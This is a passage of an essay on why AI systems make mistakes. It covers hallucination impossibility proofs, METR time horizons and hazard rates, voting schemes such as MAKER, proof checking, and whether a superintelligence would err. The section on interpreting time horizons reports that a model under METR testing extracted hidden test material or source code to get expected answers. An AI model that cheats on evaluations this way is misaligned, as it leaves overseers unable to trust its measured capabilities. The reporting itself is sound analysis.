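Turing also linked error to learning. In a passage from the 1947 lecture, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he imagines a machine that rewrites its own instructions, like a pupil who learns much from a master and adds more by his own work. In 1950 he argued that what a machine has learned can never be completely certain, because if it were, the machine could not unlearn it. His argument concerns certainty, not correctness. Once the halving algorithm has found the true spam rule, it makes no more mistakes, but it would still delete that rule if it received a contradictory label.

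### Questions built to defeat a given model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) applied a similar argument to language models. They assume that every question has exactly one right answer and that some program can compute it. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, along with each model's answer to every question. They then define the right answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the right answer to the second question as something other than the second model's, and so on. In this small invented example, the right answer is always one more than the number in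 bold.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 8 | 1 |
| Model B | 2 | **7** | 4 |
| Model C | 5 | 9 | **3** |
| Right answer | 5 | 8 | 4 |

Every model gets at least one question wrong, even if the list of models is infinite. In a second version of the proof, each right answer differs from the answers of all the models listed so far. Model A is then wrong about every question, model B about every question from the second onward, and model C about every question from the third onward.

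The method requires a list of models that a program can generate. Xu and colleagues point out that such a list can include all current language models, because their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For the wider class of all computable models, they define a separate set of right answers for each model. Suzuki and colleagues strengthened the result by proving that there is a single set of right answers on which every computable model makes infinitely many mistakes. But no program can compute those answers, because it would itself be a computable model that made no mistakes.

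For the same reason, the original theorem rules out less than its title suggests. Xu and colleagues assume that the right answers are computable, so some program gives all of them. Their theorem shows that no single model can learn the right answers in every possible case they define. A developer who wants a model to do arithmetic or answer legal questions does not need it to do that.

Xu and colleagues argue that their result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. It does apply to some real questions. For example, a model that may answer only "yes" or "no" cannot correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" But the theorem does not show that such questions are common. In the worlds the proof constructs, the models are wrong nearly all the time, but only because the proof chooses right answers that contradict them. Suzuki and colleagues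 show that even infinitely many failures can be extremely rare in ordinary use.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot hallucinate if it never answers. But once it answers a question that was not in its training data, however many others it has refused, there is some possible world in which that answer is wrong. In their view, the theorem does not apply to models that use databases, calculators or other tools, because these supply information about the right answers beyond the training examples. However, a model with a calculator is still computable, so a mathematician could construct another set of right answers that the combination would fail to match. The calculator helps because it gives users the correct arithmetic they want.

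The paper also lists natural problems that can take more computation than a model has. Some take a very long time with any method. Writing out every 30-letter sequence of A's and B's, for instance, means producing about a billion sequences. Others, such as finding a subset of given numbers that adds up to a target, are hard in the worst case only if P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science, is true. Even when the worst case is hard, other cases can be easy, and a better method can make an apparently hard problem easy. Computing the 50th Fibonacci number directly from the usual recursive definition takes tens of billions of steps, while a program that stores the last two numbers needs about 50 additions. Xu and colleagues suggest that good prompts reduce hallucination partly by steering models toward such efficient methods.

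### Tasks that take too many steps

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) bases its impossibility claim on how much computation a language model does. Most such models are transformers, networks that compare every token in the input with every other. Sikka and Sikka estimate that a transformer performs about N² × d operations on an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, whatever the input means. When they gave a small Llama model different prompts of 17 tokens each, it always performed 109,243,372,873 operations.

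"Hallucination Stations" argues that a language model cannot correctly do a task that needs more operations than the model performs in processing the prompt. According to its theorem, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, and the work needed grows at least as fast as n³, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate". The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, which shows that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less.

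The basic point is sound, since no solver can finish a task in fewer steps than the task requires, but the limit is less restrictive than it looks. If d is 3,000 and the prompt has 1,000 tokens, N² × d is three billion, while a task of cubic difficulty with n below 1,000 needs fewer than one billion steps, ignoring constant factors. The model has too few steps only when n is larger than d, which here requires a prompt of more than 3,000 tokens. Many modern models do accept much longer prompts, as Sikka and Sikka note.

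The paper also uses "hallucination" more broadly than most people do, counting even a correct answer as one if the model didn't carry out the full calculation. Its theorem therefore doesn't establish that the model's answer will be wrong.

In two of their examples, they confuse a slow method with a hard problem. They group counting the strings of length k that can be formed from n tokens with listing them all, although the count is just nᵏ. They also say that, without approximations or precomputed bounds, verifying that a salesperson's route through 20 cities is the shortest possible means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ other routes. But a method that Held and Karp published in 1962 finds the exact shortest route by storing the best partial routes, which takes roughly 20² × 2²⁰, or about 420 million, steps.

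The main disagreement is over whether the limit applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each extra token adds computation. At the small Llama model's average of about 6.4 billion operations per token, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 64 trillion operations. Sikka and Sikka still doubt that this is enough, because each step is subject to the same limit and models cannot write enough steps for many complex tasks. The first reason is weak, since a person with pencil and paper also does a long calculation in small steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that, with enough intermediate steps, idealised transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including tasks of cubic difficulty. Their theorem does not guarantee that training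 will find such a transformer.

The second reason is stronger. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs one at a time, takes at least 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. No amount of intelligence can reduce that number, though a model can write a few lines of code that print all the moves.

Sikka and Sikka accept that such combinations can do more than the single language model to which their limit applies. They write that several models working together can "obviously achieve higher abilities", and they also mention systems that combine a model with other components or more rigorous methods. Their argument is therefore a reason not to rely on one unaided model for a long calculation, but it does not establish a limit on AI systems in general.

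### Networks that exist but no program can find

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen proved another kind of limit in *The Difficulty of Computing Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* (2022). They studied problems such as reconstructing a medical image from a few measurements. For some families of these problems, an accurate and stable neural network exists, but no training program can reliably find it.

The reason is that a computer can read only a finite number of digits of any measurement. Suppose two numbers arrive one digit at a time and a program has to name the smaller one, with either answer acceptable if they are equal. If they are equal, the program still has to answer at some point, perhaps after a thousand matching digits. It will then give the same answer for any two numbers that begin with those digits, including a pair in which the number it names is the larger one. A program that waits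 until it sees a difference is never wrong, but it never answers when the numbers are equal. Turing described the same choice between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

In the Cambridge and Oslo result, the barrier depends on the accuracy required. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which no training program can find a network accurate to K digits with a probability above one half. A program can reach K − 1 digits on these problems, but it may need an arbitrarily large amount of data. It can reach K − 2 digits with a limited number of examples. That is four digits if K is 6, which may be ample for an image, but only one digit if K is 3.

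The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not how many real imaging tasks are among them. Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which a program can compute stable and accurate networks, so an engineer may be able to show that a particular task meets those conditions.

### Games with an exact answer

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. One of their programs calculated the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. Others searched forward from the start of the game and used those results to show that each side could always get at least a draw.

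Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof took only about 10¹⁴ calculations. To show that a player can force at least a draw, the program has to consider every move by the opponent but needs only one good reply to each. The proof therefore guarantees at least a draw to a player who follows its strategy from the start, but it does not give the best move in every position that a player could reach by departing from that strategy.

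Chess is too large for anyone to have solved it from the starting position, but endgame tables give the exact result when few pieces remain. A program builds a table by working backward:

1. It lists every legal position with the chosen pieces.
2. It marks the positions in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
3. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
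4. It repeats the third step until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

When a capture or promotion changes the pieces on the board, the program takes the result from a table it has already built. Complete tables now exist for up to seven pieces, including the two kings, and contain more than 400 trillion positions. Some wins take over 500 moves, far more than a human player could plan.

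Researchers can check the moves of learned chess programs against these tables. Haque, Wei and Müller did this in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) with Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human player. They counted a move as a mistake if it changed the result, for example by turning a win into a draw. The neural network made such mistakes when it chose moves without searching ahead. Adding search removed most of them, but some remained even in endings with very few pieces.

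A player can have such lapses and still be strong, because few opponents will reach those positions and take advantage of them, but a perfect player cannot have any. A program that was wrong about one seven-piece position in a million would still be wrong about more than 400 million positions. Superhuman Go programs have also lost to opponents who found their weak spots. The endgame table involves no learning or understanding, but it makes no mistakes because a program has already worked out every case.

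### How a fallible model can produce dependable theorems

Mathematics has infinitely many statements, so no table can list all the answers. But a program can check a proof even if it can't find one. Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people write statements and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a relatively small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules.

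To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author can write the numbers as 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers, and show that their sum is also twice a whole number. If the author gives k + m as that number, the kernel can confirm that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). If the author gives k × m, the equation does not follow and the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing the accompanying explanation.

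The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. Suppose a model finds a valid proof of a theorem in only 1% of independent attempts. In 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof. The kernel rejects the invalid attempts, about 495 on average, so users can rely on any proof it accepts even though the model is nearly always wrong. The model may never prove some true statements, but the kernel does not accept proofs of false ones.

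This does not conflict with Turing's result. No program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, but the kernel only has to check a proof that someone has already written, which is easier. It may run out of time on a valid proof, but it then returns no result instead of a wrong one.

Mistakes can still enter in other places, such as the translation of an idea into a formal statement. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. A mathematician who forgot this convention could prove a statement other than the one they intended. Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because anything follows from them. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that every whole number both above 5 and below 3 is prime, because no such numbers exist.

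Software engineers face the same problem with specifications, the formal descriptions of what a program should do. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that deletes all its input and returns an empty list meets it. The engineer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. No proof checker can detect this omission by itself, because nothing in the specification shows that the engineer wanted the items kept.

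The checker can also be wrong, since the kernel's code, the compiler and the processor may all contain faults. Keeping the kernel small makes it easier to inspect, and users can recheck a proof with an independently written program. A false theorem would then get through only if both checkers failed on the same proof. Users also need to check which axioms a proof relies on, since Lean lets an author add new ones or leave a marked gap to fill in later.

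### What the perfect cases have in common

Perfect results are possible in these cases because the rules are fixed, a program can check the outcome against an exact standard, and there is enough computation to do so. If any of these conditions is missing, perfect results may no longer be guaranteed.

| Task | Are the rules fixed? | Can a program check the result? | Is there enough computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
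| Checkers from the starting position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess with seven pieces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess from the starting position | Yes | In principle | No |
| Checking a formal proof | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Deciding whether any given statement has a proof | Yes | Only if a proof turns up | No amount is always enough |
| Sorting email | No, because senders adapt | No, because it depends on what the recipient wants | Not the main difficulty |

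A more capable AI could help most with the third condition. It might find a shorter proof that chess is a draw, much as Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw by examining only a small fraction of its positions. It could also help people write better specifications, but they would still have to decide whether a specification expresses what they want.

Many practical tasks do not meet all three conditions but contain a part that does. Engineers can prove that a car's control program always applies the brakes within a tenth of a second of receiving a signal that a pedestrian is ahead. But the program depends on the sensor to send that signal, and no proof about the program can show that the sensor will do so in fog, at night or when the pedestrian is carrying a mattress.

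## How errors add up over long tasks, and how checking reduces them

A system can get almost every step of a task right and still fail the task. Suppose each of n steps goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and one error ruins the result. The chance of success is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

At 99% accuracy per step, e is 1%, and the system completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

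| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

When the error rate per step, e, is small, the system has an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps without an error. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, it therefore needs an error rate of about 7 in 10 million.

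In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, so its progress seems to be levelling off. But the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

### What the simple model leaves out

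The formula assumes that nobody repairs errors. A programming agent is a language model run by a program that lets it use tools over many steps. It can test its code and fix the faults that the tests reveal. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of these errors in time, 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons newer models can complete longer tasks.

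The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of ten and then gets 10% of the steps wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine. Its average error rate is 1% per step, yet it completes 100 steps without error in 90% of runs, because all its errors occur in the remaining 10%.

Finally, the error rate may change during the task. One mistake can make later ones more likely, as with the imitator that ends up in situations its expert never faced.

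### The half-life of an AI agent

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has measured how quickly their success rate falls as tasks get longer. It hired skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed them. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, usually six times each. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts its success rate from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

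Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This chance is called the hazard rate, and if it is constant, success declines like the radioactivity of an isotope:

success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

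The model also predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon:

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, this gives 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord thought the fit was good enough to suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

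The prediction is less accurate for a newer model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR added to its chart in May 2026. METR estimates the model's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes and its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, a ratio of at most about 0.19. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be at least 5 hours 9 minutes. However, METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve, so their ratio depends partly on the type of curve it chose.

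### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

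A lower k means better results on very long tasks but worse results on short ones. The table shows what each version implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task if the hazard is constant | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 42 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

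The bottom rows are extrapolations that depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody knows how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed 99% of the time.

A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that any individual task becomes safer as the agent proceeds. Ord had mentioned the reason in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half, which are easier per minute, have a half-life of ten hours. The hazard is constant within every task, but for the whole collection the 50% horizon is 2 hours 36 minutes and the 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.24. The hazard appears to fall because, as tasks get longer, a larger share of the agent's successes comes from the easier group.

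*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no matter how precisely researchers measure the curves in this debate, none of them can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard, the risk of failing in the next minute, changes during the task. If the hazard is constant, an agent succeeds in both of two separate runs as often as it succeeds in one run of a task twice as long, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises during a task, the single task with the same success rate is less than twice as long, because its later minutes carry more risk. If the hazard falls, that task is more than twice as long.

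Zhao applied this test to METR's published records of individual runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, all five of the most capable models showed signs of a rising hazard. In the newer release, three of the five leading models that allowed the strictest comparison showed signs of a rise. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, excluding those with estimated times, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

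A separate calculation by Merlet Echavarría, reported by Zhao, points to the same conclusion. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard were constant, it would be four times shorter.

These results assume things the data cannot confirm, such as that different runs of a task fail independently. There is also a simpler explanation than a rising hazard. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI. METR's records can't distinguish these explanations because they don't include the same task at different lengths.

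### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that could be made any length. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up the numbers for that turn's words and add them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

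The models became less accurate as the number of turns grew, only partly because long inputs are harder for them to handle. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun, and a text full of wrong totals tends to continue with more of them.

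The problem was no less severe in larger models, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. An engineer can also keep old errors out of the model's input by starting each step with a fresh record, as long as that step doesn't need the details of earlier ones.

The experiment shows that the error rate can rise during a task even when the later steps are no harder. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, where a failed test may also alert the agent to its mistake. An error in the record can make another error more likely if the model copies it, or less likely if the model detects it.

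### How much to read into a time horizon

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole. The human completion times come from people new to the task, so an employee who already knows the project would often be faster.

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in these estimates could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the individual values.

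Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

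Cheating can make a model's measured time horizon ambiguous. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes extracted hidden test material or source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how the researchers treated these attempts.

In November 2026, METR updated its chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful.

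Agents' measured success rates are lower on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do at work, and that the gap is growing. The benchmark and workplace figures cover different tasks, though, so the difference doesn't show that either is wrong.

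OpenAI's figures also don't fit a single half-life. If the longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones, a constant hazard would cut the success rate from 46% to 21%, well below the reported 35%. Mixed difficulty is again a likely reason, since the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run but only 25% of those involving writing code for running models.

### Reliability and average success

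Two agents with the same average success rate can be different to work with. Suppose each has a 60% success rate across 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds at the same 60 tasks and always fails at the other 40, while agent B has a 60% chance of success at every task. Agent A is more consistent, so its users can learn which tasks to give it, but retrying a failed task doesn't help. Agent B is unpredictable, but if a program can recognise a correct result, five attempts at a task will produce one 99% of the time.

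Real agents show a mixture of the two. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, which was about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures reliability separately from average success. It assesses whether an agent gets the same result each time (consistency), whether it copes with small changes such as a reworded instruction (robustness), whether its confidence indicates when it will fail (predictability), and how much harm its failures do (safety). Its tests of 14 models found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

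This is consistent with the growth in METR's time horizons. An agent's average can rise when it starts to complete new tasks some of the time, even if it does not become dependable on any task. The study dates from February 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

### Three votes instead of one

One way to reduce errors without a better model is to ask several times and take the majority answer. With three independent votes, each wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong if exactly two votes are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

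3e²(1 − e) + e³

If e is 1%, this is 0.0298%, or about 3 in 10,000. The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes give the same answer. If they differ, there is no majority, and the program can repeat the vote.

| Votes per step | Error rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing a million steps |
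|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.997% | 71% |

Seven calls per step are thus enough for a system that usually fails a 100-step task to usually complete a million steps, provided the votes are independent and usually right. Taking the majority of three votes lowers a 40% error rate only to 35%, and it raises a 60% error rate to 65%.

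Voting helps much less when errors have shared causes. Suppose that in 0.1% of cases the question is misleading and every vote is wrong, and that each vote is independently wrong in another 0.9% of cases. Three votes then have an error rate of about 0.12%, four times what it would be if all errors were independent, and adding more votes cannot bring it below 0.1%. If all the errors are shared in this way, voting does not reduce the error rate.

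Errors often have shared causes. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a METR task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt on a third of the tasks, so a vote among its attempts would have failed on those too. Using different models or rewording the question may help, but models trained on similar text can learn the same false claims.

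Voting also works only when a program can compare the answers. This is easy for numbers but hard for website designs, because two good designs can be different. An exact check, such as a proof checker, avoids both problems, because one correct attempt is enough even if it is in the minority.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle takes just over a million moves, and a single wrong one spoils the solution.

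Their system, called MAKER, gave each move to a separate call to a language model.

1. The model received the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the current position of the discs and the previous move. It did not see the rest of the history.
2. It answered with the next move and the position that would result.
3. The system discarded any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, and asked again. The researchers call this red-flagging.
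4. It collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other.
5. The winning position became the starting point for the next call.

The rule in step 4 works better than a fixed number of votes. Suppose there are two possible answers and each vote is right 99% of the time. For any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer three ahead, swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer three ahead. The swapped sequence has three fewer right votes and three more wrong ones, so it is 99³ times less likely, and the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a million. The system uses only 3.06 votes on average, because it takes more than three only when the first three disagree.

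MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move. The run would also have succeeded under a weaker rule, where the first answer to get three votes wins. With a 1% error rate per vote, that rule would have produced about ten wrong moves, so the error rate per vote must have been below 1% on most moves.

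Some moves needed far more votes than independent errors would explain, which suggests that the errors had a shared cause. Red-flagging, which discards rambling or badly formatted answers, was meant to reduce such errors. These answers are a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, so discarding them removes some of the errors that would otherwise recur.

The design also prevents self-conditioning, since no call's input includes earlier mistakes. But it works only because of several features of the puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to find one. The current position and the previous move contain all the information needed to choose the next move. Each move has exactly one right answer, which makes votes easy to compare, and the model gets it right far more than half the time.

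Most long tasks lack these features. METR describes a typical one as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can list the steps beforehand, and a model that sees only the current state would lack information it needs. Voting on a plan is also difficult because there may be several good ones, and if every call misunderstands the customer in the same way, they will all vote for the wrong plan. The experiment shows that a small error rate per step need not limit the length of a task with known steps. It doesn't show how much of a software project or a scientific study people could break down in this way.

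### The price of another factor of ten

The computation needed to make errors ten times rarer depends on the developer's method. With MAKER's lead rule, it depends on how accurate a single vote is. These figures again assume independent votes and two possible answers.

| Error rate of a single vote | Extra votes per step, on average, for a tenfold reduction in errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.3 |
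| 30% | 7 |
| 40% | 28 |
| 49% | about 2,900 |

Voting takes little compute when a model is already accurate, but it helps little when the model is barely better than chance. A task with ten times as many steps needs an error rate per step ten times lower to have the same chance of success. If each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong, reaching that lower rate takes an average of half a vote more per step, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

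A second reviewer can have a similar effect. If it catches 90% of errors, one in ten remains. Another reviewer that catches 90% of those cuts the error rate by another factor of ten, but only if it doesn't miss the same kinds of errors as the first.

Building a better model reduces errors more slowly than checking does. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, requiring another nine of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, cuts the longest task a model can manage to a tenth of its length. To recover that length, the 50% horizon has to double 3.3 times, which takes nearly two years if it doubles every seven months and about 13 months if it doubles every four. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord describes a scaling relationship in which halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computation. If that relationship holds, a tenfold reduction through computation alone would take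 about 10²⁰ times as much.

Developers also have to show that errors have become rarer, and voting doesn't reduce the amount of testing this requires. To establish with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and ten times as many for each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate. To show that the error rate is low enough to give even odds of completing a million steps without an error, they would need about 4.3 million flawless trials. METR gives a related reason for not publishing 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be more sensitive to faulty tasks.

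## Would a far more capable AI still make mistakes?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, so predictions about its mistakes must rest on definitions, analogies and the failures of the strongest systems so far. The most careful claim in its favour is that people could not foresee its mistakes, which is much weaker than saying it would make none.

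### Agents whose errors nobody can predict

Arbital's "efficient agent" makes no error that a given observer could systematically predict. It is epistemically efficient, meaning the observer cannot tell beforehand whether its estimates will be too high or too low. It is also instrumentally efficient, meaning the observer cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chooses.

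An efficient agent can be wrong every time. Suppose it estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in each of 1,000 stars, and half the estimates are 10% too high and half are 10% too low, with no pattern anyone can find. All 1,000 estimates are wrong, but nobody can improve on them. If they were all 10% too high, an observer who noticed could correct each one by dividing it by 1.1, so the agent would not be efficient relative to that observer.

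Arbital compares epistemic efficiency to the prices of heavily traded shares. These prices can be badly wrong, and they sometimes fall sharply. But someone who claims they can reliably predict 10% changes over a month in the share prices of large American companies is almost certainly mistaken. If a trader makes steady money from a simple scheme for selling options, it is probably because the scheme carries a small risk of losing all the gains at once.

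Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates the instrumental part with two chess programs, one from 1985 and one from 2015. A decent amateur might have noticed that the older program moved its queen more often than it needed to in order to win, but an ordinary player can find no such habit in the newer one. If the newer program makes a strange move, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks.

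This holds only relative to ordinary players. Arbital does not regard chess programs as efficient relative to all of humanity, because even the strongest program's apparent mistakes might be real. The endgame tables described earlier confirm that a superhuman program can fail to win a won position.

The time machine in the metaphor tries every possible action, looks at the future each would lead to, and picks the best. According to Arbital, this machine is more powerful than any superintelligence. It could find a 4,096-bit encryption key at once, because it would see which key worked. An efficient agent might never find the key, and it would still be efficient unless the observer knew a way to do better.

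### Would it correct every bias it could foresee?

A comment on Arbital's article argues that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. It starts from two premises:

- The system corrects any bias that it knows it has.
- It is better than people at predicting the errors that remain in its own estimates.

If a person could foresee one of the system's errors, the system could foresee it too, by the second premise, and would already have corrected it, by the first. So no person could foresee any of its errors.

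The argument works only if the system can foresee everything that any observer can, so the second premise has to be stronger than it sounds. Suppose the system can foresee 990 of 1,000 recurring errors in its work and a person can foresee only five. The system is far better at the task, but it is not efficient relative to that person if one of those five is among the ten it misses. An observer who has kept a record of the system's past forecasts, for example, may have evidence that the system lacks.

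The premise that known mistakes get corrected is more plausible for estimates than for skills. Someone who knows their estimates run 10% too high can lower them, but a tennis player who knows her backhand is weak can't fix it overnight. Organisations also leave known mistakes uncorrected. Arbital notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as the company dismisses its chief executive, even though many investors had long known that keeping him was a mistake. The mistake continued because those investors had no way to profit from correcting it.

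Paul Christiano, in the same discussion, questioned how much depends on efficiency, since he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that needed it. Most concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways. In his view, when a system becomes better at everything, people find it harder to contribute anything useful, but neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind. The respondent defended efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, but conceded that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

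Christiano's objection separates two claims that people often confuse. An AI could make mistakes that specialists foresee and still be capable enough to transform an economy or cause a disaster.

### The argument that skill requires failure

One argument that a superintelligence would make mistakes starts from the way learners acquire skills.

1. Intelligence is valuable because it leads to successful action, and a learner becomes good at acting by acting.
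2. A learner that tries something it can't yet do will sometimes fail.
3. However capable it becomes, there will be harder tasks it has not mastered.
4. What it learned on earlier tasks carries over only partly to new ones.
5. There is therefore always an "incompetence gap", a range of tasks that it can attempt but not do reliably. A superintelligence that works in this range will make mistakes there.

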